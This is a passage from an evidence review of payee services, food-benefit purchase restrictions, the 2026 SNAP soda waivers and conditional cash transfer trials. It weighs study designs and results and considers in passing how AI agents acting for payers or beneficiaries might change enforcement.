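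Money management advice has a mixed record when no one holds the client's money. *A Randomized Clinical Trial of a Money Management Intervention for Veterans* describes a single session of one to three hours on budgeting, benefits and avoiding exploitation. Researchers offered it to 87 veterans with psychiatric disabilities and compared them with 97 in usual care. Six months later, they found no difference between the groups on any outcome. Veterans who said they had used the budget did spend more responsibly than the comparison group, but people who keep to a budget may be more careful to begin with.

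Psychiatric News (2014) reports a trial with 84 veterans who had applied for disability benefits. Over four sessions, counsellors explained the benefits to one group and used motivational techniques to encourage work. That group's average days worked rose by more than three, from 6.6, while the average did not change in a group that heard only about VA services. Nobody took control of the veterans' money, and the outcome was employment rather than drug use.

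### What the reviews add

The systematic review covers 18 articles on payee services, found in searches that ended in 2017. The reviewers judged the effects on health and behaviour to be "largely beneficial or neutral", but rated most of the studies poor or moderate in quality. The harms they found were mostly to the relationship between client and payee. Only one of the 18, Conrad's, randomly assigned people to a payee service.

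Two of the observational studies followed people in the same programme for homeless people with serious mental illness. In the earlier study, days of homelessness fell over the first three months by 56% among people who had just acquired a payee and by 48% among other beneficiaries. The later study followed 1,457 beneficiaries for up to a year and found no link between payees and housing. Neither study found a link between payees and substance use.

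One study followed 56 people in Chicago, whose time in state hospitals fell by an average of 61 days in the year after they enrolled with a payee service. The study had no comparison group, and people tend to enrol after a bad year, so some would have improved anyway. Bias can also make payees look less helpful than they are. In San Francisco, men with HIV who had payees were more likely to report depression, perhaps because the Social Security Administration assigns payees to people who are already unwell.

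Tsai, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Review of Financial Interventions for Adults Experiencing Behavioral Health Conditions*, concluded that payees had the strongest evidence of any financial intervention, with less substance use and better money management. But their search, which covered 1900 to 2022, yielded only 18 articles, of which four reported randomised trials. Tsai told Dolan (2024), in *Financial interventions have a "ripple effect" among adults with mental illness*, that he was surprised to find so little that was new.

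University of Pittsburgh researchers ran a newer trial that could have added a good deal to this evidence. They offered people with HIV a payee service built around the client's own choices, to see whether paying the rent on time would help them keep taking their medicine. In a pilot without a comparison group, the number with the virus under control rose from seven of 18 to 16 of 18 in six months. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Impact of Representative Payee Services on ART Adherence Among Marginalized People*, the researchers planned to randomise 160 people and let another 50 choose, but enrolled only 91 in total. The trial ended in March 2024, and its record on Syfrah, last updated in April 2025, lists the protocol as the only publication.

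One sizeable trial has studied relatives, the most common kind of payee. Researchers in North Carolina randomly assigned 303 people to payeeship as usual or to a session that helped the beneficiary and relative plan how to use the money together, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Improving Representative Payeeship for People With Psychiatric Disabilities and Their Families*. The record lists the trial as completed but includes no results. Everyone in the trial had a family payee, so even good results would show only how to improve that arrangement.

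### Why control of the money is hard to isolate

In every trial so far, something besides the control of money differed between the groups, or control did not differ at all.

| Trial | Did control of the money differ? | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Conrad and colleagues | Yes, for about 19 people in 100 | Contact between payee and clinicians; the type of payee |
| Ries and colleagues | Hardly; everyone had the same payee | Weekly awards and messages tied to behaviour |
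| Rosen and colleagues, 2009 | Partly; most handed over a chequebook | 21 sessions on average against 8; weekly testing as part of counselling |
| Rosen and colleagues, 2010 | Yes, for most of the adviser group | 23 sessions on average against 3; testing and discussion of relapses |
| One-off session for veterans | No | The teaching itself |

The bundling is a problem for policy because a weekly meeting takes an hour of the beneficiary's time, while a payee takes away their right to spend their own income. *Representative payeeship and mental illness* (Luchins, Roberts and Hanrahan, 2003) proposed a design to separate a payee's leverage over treatment from plain money management. To isolate the effect of control, researchers could give every patient the same adviser and number of meetings and randomise only whether the adviser holds the money, but none of these trials did so.

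Small samples add to the uncertainty. By a standard calculation, a simple comparison of 22 patients with 19 has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, larger than the cocaine result in the 2010 trial. Trials this small could easily miss moderate benefits, and the statistically significant effects they report tend to be overestimates.

Everyone in these trials also volunteered. In the 2009 trial, 81 of 224 eligible veterans refused to take part, and others dropped out before assignment. Conrad and colleagues argue that a compulsory programme would probably show larger effects because more people would get a payee. They have a fair point about how many people would get one, but people who have refused a payee may respond worse to having one, by hiding income or avoiding the clinic. The trials contain no evidence on which effect is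 bigger.

### Consent and compulsion

The 2010 trial is the best guide to an AI assistant that gives advice and holds money with the user's consent. It offers some support for such an assistant, at least among people with severe mental illness who use cocaine. Applying the result to software is an inference, because a human therapist ran the weekly meetings and drug tests, and an AI agent would supply only the budget and the locked account. The null result from the one-off session gives reason to doubt that a budget alone would do much.

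Suppose the woman on $994 a month had no payee and asked an agent to set aside $645 for her rent and electricity, then asked for $100 of it back on the third of the month. An agent modelled on these trials could remind her that the rent is due and suggest waiting two days, but if she insisted, it would have to release the money. The 2009 results suggest that many people would agree to set money aside but very few would accept a delay in getting it back. A designer should therefore make the delay optional and expect most users to leave it off.

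A payee can refuse a beneficiary's request for money. Nobody in these trials was randomly assigned to a payee they had rejected, and both Rosen trials excluded people who already had a payee. The trials therefore provide no direct evidence for an agent that holds money against the beneficiary's wishes, and a state that wanted to impose such an agent would need to test it separately. Ten patients in the 2010 trial acquired payees, which suggests that a voluntary agent also carries a risk. If the agent shares what it learns about someone's spending with clinicians or SSA, a person who asked for help with budgeting could lose control of her benefits.

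## Randomised trials of restricted food benefits and conditional cash

The payee trials changed several things at once, so they could not isolate the effect of controlling the money. Trials of rules attached to benefits can come closer to isolating it, because researchers can give every household the same sum and vary only the rule. Two trials in Minnesota did this with food benefits. Trials in Malawi, Morocco and Kenya did it with cash, and their rules concerned school and health visits rather than what people bought.

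### A sugar ban and a fruit subsidy

In *Effects of Subsidies and Prohibitions on Nutrition in a Food Benefit Program* (2016), Harnack, Oakes and colleagues gave 279 low-income adults in Minneapolis and St Paul a debit card for groceries for 12 weeks. They could not legally change the rules of SNAP, so they recruited people who were not receiving it. Every four weeks they loaded each card with about what SNAP paid locally, which was $139 for someone living alone.

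Researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four sets of rules for spending money on a food-benefit card. One group could not use the card for sugary drinks, sweets or sweet baked goods. Another got back 30 cents for every dollar of benefits spent on most fruit and vegetables. A third had both the ban and the subsidy, and the fourth had neither. Everyone could spend their own money on anything. On up to three days before the trial and three near the end, interviewers telephoned participants to ask what they had eaten in the previous 24 hours.

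In the table, discretionary calories come mainly from added sugar and solid fat. The diet score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a diet follows federal guidelines.

| Group | Calories a day, before | Calories a day, near the end | Change in discretionary calories | Change in diet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | 1,840 | 1,811 | +6 | +1.6 |
| Ban | 1,865 | 1,761 | −46 | −2.3 |
| Both | 1,890 | 1,794 | −64 | +4.1 |
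| Neither | 1,647 | 1,727 | +13 | −0.2 |

The group with both rules did significantly better than the group with neither on all three measures. With the ban alone, calories fell relative to the group with neither rule, but the diet score did not improve, so people seem to have eaten less without eating better.

Even the good results are fragile. The group with neither rule reported about 200 fewer calories a day than the others at the start and still reported the fewest at the end, so it looks worst only because its intake rose from a low starting point. People who report unusually little on one occasion tend to report more on the next, so chance probably explains part of the calorie effect. Harnack and colleagues also ran 128 comparisons, of which 20 were significant, and chance alone would produce about six. None of the 20 survived a strict correction for the number of tests. That correction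 is harsh for outcomes that overlap this much, but the 2016 trial was still a promising first result that needed repeating.

Shopping receipts depend less on memory than self-reported diets do. *Financial incentives and purchase restrictions in a food benefit program* (French, Rydell and colleagues, 2017) coded the receipts of 252 of the participants. Weekly spending on sugary drinks fell by $1.40 under the ban alone and rose by $1.50 with neither the ban nor the incentive. By the end, both groups with a ban were spending about $2.30 a week on these drinks, mostly from their own money, against $4.50 in the group with neither. They could easily have kept buying as much as before, because sugary drinks had cost them only $3 to $4 of the roughly $65 a week they spent on groceries. Spending on fruit rose by $4.80 a week with both the ban and the incentive but by only $1.70 with the ban alone,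 so the ban by itself did not shift spending from sugary drinks to fruit.

Staff enforced the ban by reading receipts each week, pointing out mistakes and cancelling cards for serious misuse, not by blocking purchases at the till. They cancelled 16 cards: nine for non-food purchases, six because the person was using SNAP, and only one for buying too many ineligible foods. Most people therefore seem to have followed the rule when asked. Because no purchases were blocked, the trial provides no evidence about false refusals.

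### The family trial

Harnack, Oakes and colleagues then ran a longer trial with families, reported in *Effects of Inclusion of Food Purchase Restrictions and Incentives* (2023; journal issue 2024). They gave cards for 20 weeks to 293 adult-child pairs from households that qualified for SNAP but had not enrolled. One group had the sugar ban, another had the ban and the fruit subsidy, and a third had neither. No group had the subsidy alone. The main outcome was the diet score.

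The trial did not replicate the 2016 result. Diet scores, calories and food security changed by similar amounts in all three groups, for both adults and children. But spending on sugary drinks was again lower, at $2.66 a week with the ban and $2.06 with the ban and subsidy, compared with $4.44 with neither.

The two findings are compatible, because a difference of about $2 a week is roughly one large bottle of soda shared among a family, and the diet score covers everything a person eats. People may also have got sugar from other sources. The researchers analysed 233 adults, fewer than 80 per group, so they could have missed a small improvement, but the trial provides no evidence that a ban improves diets. This trial is the better guide of the two because it lasted longer and included children. Neither trial enrolled people on SNAP. The first evidence on SNAP recipients under a soda ban comes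 from purchase records in the states that adopted one in 2026.

The subsidy has better support. In the USDA's Healthy Incentives Pilot, a randomised trial among SNAP households, a 30% bonus raised fruit and vegetable intake by about a third of a serving a day. A bonus still depends on people knowing about it. The Brown University School of Public Health (2025) reported no significant gain in a non-randomised study of a similar scheme for Rhode Island's SNAP households. Only about one in three participants could describe the scheme correctly, and one in four reported using it.

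Some trials have compared giving people food with helping them buy their own. Berkowitz (2025) reported that a food subsidy lowered blood pressure moderately more than a delivered food box, and that both reduced food insecurity by similar amounts. An experiment in Mexico gave some households food and others cash of the same value. Baird, McIntosh and Özler (2011) recount in *Cash or Condition?* that the households given cash ate equally nutritious food and their children were just as healthy.

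### Paying girls in Malawi with and without a condition

Baird and colleagues ran an experiment in Zomba, a poor district of Malawi, in 2008 and 2009. They followed 2,284 unmarried girls and young women, aged 13 to 22, who were in school at the start. They randomised whole areas of about 250 households. They offered conditional cash to 506 girls in 46 areas and unconditional cash to 283 girls in 27 areas. They paid nothing to the other 1,495 girls, who lived in 88 areas.

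The payments averaged $10 a month, nearly a tenth of an average household's spending, and were split between the girl and her parents. In the conditional areas, the programme withheld the next month's payment from any girl who had attended less than 80% of school days. She could earn payments again by returning to school.

After two years, girls who received conditional or unconditional cash were less likely to have dropped out than girls who received none, but the effect of unconditional cash was 43% as large as that of conditional cash. The conditional group also did better in an English reading test.

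Unconditional cash, however, reduced marriage and pregnancy more than conditional cash did. Girls offered unconditional cash were 44% less likely to have married and 27% less likely to have been pregnant than girls offered no cash. Conditional cash had small, statistically insignificant effects on both. The difference between the two kinds of cash came entirely from girls who left school. Those in the conditional group lost their money the month after they dropped out, while those in the unconditional group kept receiving it and could presumably afford to wait before marrying.

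*To Condition or Not to Condition* (Kidd, 2016), a consultant's polemic against conditions, disputes the schooling result. Kidd objects that Baird and colleagues first found no advantage for conditions, then reversed this after changing their sample and asking teachers instead of girls. Baird and colleagues acknowledge that the girls' own reports gave a different answer, but they trust the teachers' reports more. The independent reading test leans the same way, which gives their choice some support. Kidd also complains that girls in the conditional group had their school fees paid. But according to a summary of the trial by Baird and colleagues, they raised the unconditional payments to match the fees, so the total value was the same.

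The evidence on mental health is thinner. *When the Money Runs Out* (Baird, McIntosh and Özler, 2019) reports that the cash reduced psychological distress while the payments lasted, and lists better psychological wellbeing among the short-term gains from unconditional cash. Kidd cites a companion paper as showing that enforcing conditions contributed to worse mental health, and suggests that girls may have had to attend schools where harassment was common. The two accounts are consistent if conditions reduced the benefit of the cash, but Kidd's suggestion about harassment is a guess.

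In 2012, more than two years after the payments stopped, the researchers interviewed the young women again. Unconditional cash had reduced marriages, births and HIV infections and improved wellbeing, but these gains had disappeared. Marriages and births had surged as soon as the money ended. Children born to these women during the programme were taller for their age, which may be a lasting benefit.

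Conditional cash had lasting effects only among a separate group of girls who had left school before the trial. Many of them returned, and they went on to complete more schooling, marry later and have fewer children, though they did not earn more. Girls in this group were offered either conditional cash or nothing, so their results can't separate the effect of the condition from the effect of the money.

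### Labels in Morocco and fines in Kenya

A trial of Morocco's Tayssir programme tested whether labelling cash as support for education could bring the benefits of paying it only if children attended school. In *Turning a Shove into a Nudge?*, Benhassine, Devoto and colleagues (2013) randomised more than 320 rural school districts. In some, families with children aged 6 to 15 received a small cash transfer with this label and no attendance condition. In others, payment depended on attendance. A control group received nothing. The researchers also varied whether the father or the mother received the money.

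The labelled money greatly increased school participation, and adding the condition made almost no difference. An extra year of schooling cost about $89 in transfers and $10 in administration. Parents in the programme came to see education as a better investment, which the researchers consider a likely explanation. But Tayssir's condition was mild. The payments were only 3% to 5% of household consumption, depending on the measure, and the programme rarely fined anyone because most families complied.

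Fines were common in Kenya's cash programme for orphans and vulnerable children. The programme paid households 3,000 shillings (about $40) every two months, about 23% of their consumption, and told them to spend it on the children's health and schooling. In half of the treatment areas, chosen at random, it was also meant to deduct 500 shillings, a sixth of the payment, for each failure to meet a condition, such as a missed clinic visit.

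*A fine predicament* (Heinrich and Knowles, 2020) reanalysed the survey data from that trial. Over two years, about a third of households in the areas with fines had a payment reduced, compared with fewer than 1% in the areas with only the label. The poorest households were the most likely to lose money. They cut their spending on things other than food, such as clothing or medicine, by about 140 shillings a month per adult, roughly a sixth of the average in the label areas. Heinrich and Knowles found no detectable gain from the fines in enrolment, attendance, vaccinations or vitamin supplements.

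The fines probably did little because families did not understand them. In the areas with only a label, 73% of households believed they had to follow rules to keep the money. In the areas with fines, households were 17 percentage points more likely to know about the fines, but they had no clearer idea of the rules. Volunteers did most of the monitoring, and two years into the programme they had still not told many families about the fines.

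The study compared only eight clusters of households, and its estimate for missed school days ranged from about a third fewer to a quarter more, so it could not rule out a useful effect on schooling. The finding on spending is stronger because it held up after a correction for multiple tests. By 2011, however, the difference in the poorest households' spending had disappeared, perhaps because inflation had eroded the payments, and nobody knows whether officials were still imposing fines by then. The spending finding also applies to badly explained fines, and a programme that warned families first might do better.

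### Who misses the conditions

Anagol, Fujiwara and Navarrete (2025), in *Conditioning Out the Poor?*, reanalysed five trials of conditional cash to see whom conditions exclude. They counted a child as missing the conditions if the child was eligible but not enrolled in school at the end of the trial. In Morocco, a child also had to have attended at least once in a given month to meet the conditions. They compared what the children's families had consumed before the payments began. The last column below gives the benefit of conditional cash, excluding any benefit from schooling, as a share of what the same budget would achieve if every eligible family received it.

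| Programme | Children missing the conditions | Their families' consumption, compared with families who met them | Payment as a share of consumption | Benefit compared with unconditional cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi | 36.8% | 25% lower | 25.2% | 67.5% |
| Morocco | 20.8% | 4–6% lower | 3.0% | 93–96% |
| Mexico | 19.7% | 4–6% lower | 18.4% | 93–96% |
| Tanzania | 15.6% | 4–6% lower | 6.2% | 93–96% |
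| Nicaragua | 9.0% | 8% higher | 11.2% | about 100% |

Most of the excluded children were teenagers, and outside Nicaragua their families were poorer than average. Dropping the condition would have produced nearly 50% more welfare from the same money in Malawi, but at most about 7% more in the other four countries. The loss from the condition is larger when a programme concentrates on teenagers. For Mexican children aged 13 and over, conditional cash produces about 84% of the welfare that unconditional cash would.

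These figures assume that a household receives no money for a child who is out of school. Programmes are often more lenient, especially Mexico's, so the real loss there was probably smaller. But the calculation also leaves out the cost of checking compliance, and including it would favour unconditional cash.

### When schooling outweighs the lost money

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a payer has $400 a month for a village of ten eligible families with one child each. Eight families live on $200 a month and send their child to school when the payer requires it. The other two live on $150, and their children work whatever the payer does. If the payer requires school attendance, the eight families receive $50 each and the two poorer families receive nothing. If it doesn't, all ten receive $40.

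Comparing the two requires an assumption about how much more a dollar is worth to a poorer family. Anagol and colleagues use a formula in which a family that consumes c has welfare of −1/(2c²), so the value of an extra dollar falls with the cube of consumption. An extra dollar is worth about 2.4 times as much to a family consuming $150 a month as to one consuming $200. The table measures c in hundreds of dollars a month and multiplies the results by 1,000 to give welfare points for one year of payments.

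| | Conditional cash | Unconditional cash |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight families on $200 | $50, worth 45.0 points | $40, worth 38.2 points |
| Each of the two families on $150 | Nothing | $40, worth 83.7 points |
| Whole village | 360 points | 473 points |

The condition gives the eight families an extra $10 each, worth 54 points in total, but the two poorest families lose 167 points. Without counting the schooling, conditional cash scores 113 points lower than unconditional cash.

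Now suppose one of the eight children would be working without the payer's condition. Anagol and colleagues assume that a child's work adds 15% to a family's consumption, here $30 a month, so the family loses 23 points when the child stops working. They also assume that schooling raises consumption by 3% for the next 50 years, with each year counting for a tenth less than the one before. That is worth 71 points, so each extra child in school produces a net gain of 48 points.

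One or two extra children do not make up for the 113 points. With three, the gain is 144 points and the condition is worth having. A single extra child would be enough only if schooling raised consumption by about 6%, twice the assumed rate.

The result depends heavily on how poor the excluded families are. If those two families also lived on $200, conditional cash would be only 22 points behind, and one extra child would justify it. The result also depends on the weight given to poverty. With a logarithmic formula, under which a dollar is worth a third more to the poorer family, conditional cash provides 92% of the benefit of unconditional cash, instead of 76%, before schooling is counted.

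When Anagol and colleagues added schooling to the real trials in this way, conditional cash did at least as well as unconditional cash everywhere except Malawi, where it still achieved only about 82% of the benefit. They also tried assuming that parents already make the best choice for their family. On that assumption, if a family declines schooling when the money is unconditional, the schooling is worth no more to them than the child's earnings. Conditions then add little, and in Malawi the payer would have to value schooling about nine times as highly as families do to justify them.

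The argument therefore depends on whether parents undervalue school. The Moroccan trial suggests that some do, since the programme raised their opinion of school. But a label was enough to change their minds, so their low opinion of school was a reason to persuade them rather than fine them.

### The case for conditions

The best long-run evidence comes from PROGRESA, Mexico's conditional cash programme. J-PAL describes a study that traced families twenty years later. Children who were infants when the payments began were more likely to finish secondary school than children whose families joined 18 months later. Those who had been about to start secondary school had higher incomes as adults. Baird and colleagues (2019) cite another study, in which exposure added 1.3 years of schooling for both sexes but raised earnings significantly only for women.

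Few anti-poverty programmes have such long-lasting results, but these studies compare conditional cash with later payments or less exposure. They show that the whole package worked but cannot show how much the condition contributed. Other evidence suggests that it contributed a good deal. A simulation of PROGRESA cited in *Cash or Condition?* found that unconditional payments would have raised schooling only 20% as much. Mexican families who did not realise that the money depended on attendance also enrolled fewer of their children than families who knew. That comparison was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

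Across 35 studies that Heinrich and Knowles describe, conditional programmes raised the odds of enrolment by 41% and unconditional ones by 23%, a difference that was not significant. But programmes that monitored and enforced their conditions did significantly better than those with no conditions. Enforcement need not cost much. In Mexico, administering the conditions cost about 2% of the value of the transfers. Conditions may also make cash easier for voters to accept, though Kidd says there is no robust evidence of this.

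A payer whose only goal is to raise enrolment therefore has a reasonable case for conditions, particularly where many teenagers would otherwise leave school. The case is weaker if the payer also cares about what happens to families that don't meet them. One compromise is to pay every family a basic amount and add a bonus for attendance, so that a family that misses the condition loses only the bonus.

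AI agents could change this balance by making enforcement cheap, though no trial described here has tested one. PROGRESA enforced its conditions lightly, and Brazil's programme often starts with a warning and considers the reasons for an absence. An agent working for the payer could match school records to payments every month and deduct money for every missed condition, which would remove much of that leniency. The closest evidence of what might follow comes from Kenya, where the poorest families lost the most. An agent working for the family could make the system less harsh by explaining the rules before a payment is due and requesting waivers, such as the one Kenya allowed when a child had no school or clinic within reach.

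## Purchase records from the 2026 SNAP soda restrictions

Unlike the Minnesota trials, the restrictions that ten states began between 1 January and 20 April 2026 applied to people on SNAP. By August, two teams of economists had compared grocery receipts from those states with receipts from the rest of the country. Both found that SNAP households were buying about an eighth less of the restricted drinks.

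### From a state's list to the till

For two decades USDA refused every request for such a ban. It rejected Minnesota's 2003 request because it thought any definition of junk food was too arbitrary, and New York City's 2010 request partly because it expected a ban on sugary drinks to be too complex, according to *The Effects of SNAP Sugary Drink Restrictions on Consumption and Welfare* (Allcott, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2026). In 2025 the Trump administration began approving such requests.

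Under a waiver, the state defines the restricted products and USDA approves the definition. Shops must work out which of their products fit it and change their tills so that SNAP cards can't be used to buy them. Idaho told shops to switch over on 15 February, not earlier. USDA starts sending undercover shoppers 90 days after a state's start date, and a shop that keeps failing can lose the right to accept SNAP.

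The states' definitions differ in ways a shopper could hardly guess. The table shows how four states' wording, as given in *Short-Run Impacts of SNAP Restriction Waivers on Beverage Purchases* (Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas, 2026), applies to three ordinary products.

| Product | Idaho | Utah | Louisiana | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cola sweetened with cane sugar | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
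| Bottled still lemonade, 10% juice | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Chocolate-covered wafer bar | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |

Utah counts only carbonated drinks as soft drinks. Louisiana's soft-drink definition covers a carbonated drink only if it contains high-fructose corn syrup or artificial sweeteners. Read literally, it doesn't cover a cane-sugar cola, though a Louisiana shop may well block the purchase anyway. Idaho doesn't count anything containing flour as candy.

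Even the two research teams read Louisiana's list of restricted products differently. Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas include sports drinks and fruit drinks, while Allcott and colleagues leave them out, a reading that fits the wording better. Shops that code thousands of products from the same text will probably make similar mistakes.

Iowa excluded any food its sales tax covers instead of writing a new list. Shops already had to know which products were taxable, so the rule was easy to adopt, but it carried over odd distinctions from tax law. It excluded marshmallows, sweetened coconut, caramel corn and granola bars without flour. The state had to make an exception for seeds and plants that produce food, which are taxable but which SNAP has long covered. In December 2025, less than three weeks before the start date, USDA signed an amended approval that also excluded prepared foods. The restrictions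 lasted six months, until the June court ruling.

Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas have no figure for what compliance costs shops, but they looked for signs of it. Over the year to June 2026, the number of shops authorised to take SNAP fell by 7.8% in the ten states and by 8.5% in states with no waiver. SNAP households in the ten states also paid slightly less per ounce for soda after the bans. Shops do not seem to have left the programme or raised soda prices because of the rules, although a small shop could still have needed a lot of staff time to comply. The cost to manufacturers is more visible. Food Dive, a trade publication, reported an estimate of $300 million in lost sales for the candy industry.

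### Why a ban might change nothing

Economists had a good reason to expect the restrictions to have no effect. Most SNAP households spend more on groceries than their benefits cover. If they can't use their benefits for soda, they can use them for more of their other food and buy the soda with their own money.

Suppose a mother with two children in Idaho has $2,000 a month, of which $353 is her SNAP benefit. She spends $505 on groceries, including $45 on soda. The $353 and $505 are recent national averages for SNAP households, and $45 is about what a family of three in the ten states spent on the drinks before those states excluded them. For simplicity, she pays for all her soda with her SNAP card.

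| Each month | Before the ban | After the ban, if money is interchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| Soda on the card | $45 | $0 |
| Soda from her own money | $0 | $45 |
| Other groceries on the card | $308 | $353 |
| Other groceries from her own money | $152 | $107 |

She buys the same food as before. The ban would force her to change what she buys only if her non-soda groceries cost less than $353.

It is uncertain how many SNAP households, like hers, spend more on food than their benefit. Older studies put the share at 84%, and at 94% among customers of one grocery chain. In the sample used by Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas it was 48%, which they attribute partly to a 20% rise in benefits in 2021. Their measure is rough because they had to assume that each household received the average benefit for its size. If it is close to right, standard theory predicts that soda purchases will fall in many households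 but not in the rest.

Before publishing, Allcott and colleagues asked 336 economics and public health researchers for forecasts. About 29% expected no effect, and 12% expected a fall of 25% or more.

### What households bought

Both studies compared the change in purchases in the ten states with the change elsewhere over the same months. This removes the effect of national trends, but it assumes that purchases in both groups of states would have followed the same trend without the bans, as they largely had before.

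| | Allcott and colleagues | Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts | Numerator panel, January 2025 to June 2026 | NielsenIQ panel, July 2025 to June 2026 |
| SNAP households | 15,261, of which 3,291 in the ten states | 5,073, of which 1,151 in the ten states |
| How they identified SNAP households | Income and use of the SNAP card | Households' own survey answers |
| Outcome | Excluded drinks, apart from fruit drinks | Soda |
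| Fall in purchases | 12.4% | 13%, or 24 ounces per household a month |
| 95% interval | 10.4% to 14.4% | About 6% to 20% |

The fall that Allcott and colleagues measured amounts to 34 fewer 12-ounce cans per person a year. It appeared as soon as the bans began, and alternative analyses gave estimates between 10.4% and 13.6%. The team filed its analysis plan before it had any purchase data from 2026, so it could not choose its method based on the results.

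The estimate by Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas is less stable. They had no package size for 23% of the soda items, so they assumed 12 ounces for each, which is far too little if many were two-litre bottles. When they kept only households that reported being on SNAP in both 2025 and 2026, the estimated fall nearly doubled, to 47 ounces. Most of the households they dropped had not answered the later survey. There is good evidence that the restrictions reduced soda purchases, but the size of the reduction in ounces is not well supported.

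Nestle (2026), in *SNAP waivers are associated with short-term decreases in soda purchases*, cites a third figure: SNAP users of the shopping app Fetch spent about 12% less on soda in early 2026 than a year earlier. This adds little to the evidence, because NielsenIQ draws its panel from Fetch users. The comparison also has no control group, and soda purchases fell in states without bans too, from 180 to 169 ounces a month.

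The real bans had a smaller effect than the Minnesota family trial, where spending on sugary drinks was at least 40% lower under a ban. Weekly receipt checks like those in the first Minnesota trial may make people more careful than ordinary shoppers.

In 2025 the average person in the ten states bought 8.9 ounces of the excluded drinks a day, including 2.9 ounces on receipts paid at least partly with SNAP. After the bans, purchases on those receipts fell by 44%, or about 1.3 ounces, and purchases on other receipts rose by about 0.2 ounces. Numerator marks a whole receipt as SNAP if the card paid for any of it, so the remaining soda probably includes many bottles that people paid for with cash or a debit card on the same trip. It may also include soda that the tills should have blocked. Many households therefore seem to have kept buying at least part of their soda with their own money, as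 standard theory predicts.

### Why some people did not pay cash instead

Both teams favour mental accounting as the explanation: people divide their money into separate budgets and are slow to move it between them. A household that thinks of its SNAP benefit as food money will spend more on food than if it received the same amount in cash. Hacıoğlu Hoke, in *How were Extra Benefits Spent?*, found that the extra SNAP benefits paid during the pandemic raised spending on food at home by about 50 cents per dollar, more than cash does.

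In the model built by Allcott and colleagues, a household spends its usual share of income on eligible goods, plus an extra 18% of its benefit. For the mother in Idaho, the extra is $64 a month. Soda is 9% of her groceries, so about $6 of the extra goes to soda. Once the ban begins, the whole $64 goes to other groceries, and she cuts back on everything the card doesn't cover to make room. That now includes soda, so she spends another $1.50 or so less on it. In total, her soda spending falls from $45 to about $38, or 16%.

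The researchers chose 18% to reproduce the 12.4% average fall, so matching that average is not evidence for the model. The subgroups are a better test. Purchases fell by 17.3% among households that used the card for an above-median share of their groceries and by 7.0% among the rest. Allcott and colleagues take this as a sign of mental accounting, since a bigger benefit means a bigger food budget. But standard theory predicts the same pattern, because households that depend most on the card are the least able to switch to their own money.

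Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas ran a sharper test, ranking households by how far their spending on unrestricted food exceeded the average benefit for their size. In the top quarter, where people could most easily have paid cash, soda purchases fell by 40 ounces a month (18.5%). In the bottom quarter, they fell by 12.5 ounces, which was not statistically significant. This contradicts standard theory. It is also hard to reconcile with the other team's result, because a household that spends far more than its benefit will usually have a low card share. Poor measurement could explain some of the conflict, since a household that uploads few receipts appears to buy little food.

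Other explanations have less support. Allcott and colleagues surveyed recipients before and after the bans and found no change in how risky they thought soda was, so the bans probably did not work as a health warning. Neither study tests whether the trouble of making a second payment at the till put people off.

In the earlier example, the Boise man's AI agent could offer to charge his cola to a debit card. If the bans work partly because moving money between budgets takes effort, an agent that made the switch automatically might undo some of their effect. This is an inference, since neither study covers shopping by software, but such a convenience for the beneficiary could defeat the payer's purpose without breaking any rule.

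### Switching to other drinks

In states that still allowed some sugary drinks, households bought more of them. Where fruit drinks and juice stayed eligible, purchases of them rose by 5.9%, enough to replace 36% of the calories that people no longer bought in excluded drinks. Sports drinks, energy drinks and sweetened tea replaced about another 3%, for a total of 39%. An earlier model, in *SNAP Eligible Products and Behavioral Demand* (2023), had predicted that a soda ban would cut soda purchases by 18% but sugar from drinks by only 7%, because people would switch to juice.

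Allcott and colleagues found no significant switch to candy or fast-food soda. Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas found no increase in bottled water. A state that wants to reduce sugar would therefore do better with a list that covers every sugary drink, and such a list would also be easier to explain than Louisiana's.

### What a national ban would be worth

Allcott and colleagues used their result to estimate the value of excluding all sugary drinks, but not diet soda, from SNAP nationwide. Their August estimate of $1.1 billion a year is out of date, because a later version of the paper also assigns a dollar value to the stigma that recipients reported in the surveys.

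| Part of the estimate | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Lower public spending on health care | +800 |
| Recipients' gain from drinking less | +340 |
| Stigma, valued by asking people about it in surveys | −430 to −660 |
| Net effect on recipients | −90 to −320 |
| Net effect on everyone | +480 to +710 |

By these figures, the ban improves public finances but leaves the people subject to it worse off, so the payer and the beneficiary have different interests even if the policy works as intended.

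The health figure depends on a series of estimates. The researchers assume that the fall in purchases lasts ten years and that people do not replace the calories with other food. From this they calculate that the average adult recipient would lose 0.27 pounds and that there would be 33,000 fewer new cases of type 2 diabetes over the decade. Their data are too imprecise to confirm that people do not replace the calories. Calories from excluded drinks fell by about 6 per person a day, while calories from all groceries fell by an estimated 5, with a margin of error of about 12 either way. If a national ban left gaps like those in some current lists, switching to drinks that are still allowed could also cut the benefit by up to 39%, from $800 million to about $490 million.

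The $340 million gain to recipients depends on Allcott and colleagues' assumption that people would drink about a third fewer soft drinks if they had full information and perfect self-control. About 60% of SNAP recipients in their survey said that they drank soft drinks more often than they should, at least to some extent, but that does not show how much less they would choose to drink.

The researchers also assumed that every household spends more on groceries than its benefit. When they assumed instead that 10% did not, the gain fell from $8.09 to $4.84 per person a year, because a ban only narrows what those households can buy. If the gain kept falling at that rate, it would disappear once about a quarter of households spent no more than their benefit. Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas put the share at about half, so the gain could be negative even before counting stigma.

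### What the receipts leave out

Receipts show what a household bought, but not who drank it or what else they ate. Neither study includes health outcomes, and six months would be too short to see most of them. The households are also unusual because they were willing to upload their purchases for a market-research firm. Only 6% of the people who did this in the NielsenIQ sample were men.

Some people may have left SNAP because of the bans. Participation fell from 42.0 million people in July 2025 to 37.0 million in April 2026, mostly for other reasons, such as stricter work requirements. Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas estimate that the waivers reduced participation by a further 0.8%, or about 3,350 households per state, but Allcott and colleagues found no significant difference in how often households left SNAP.

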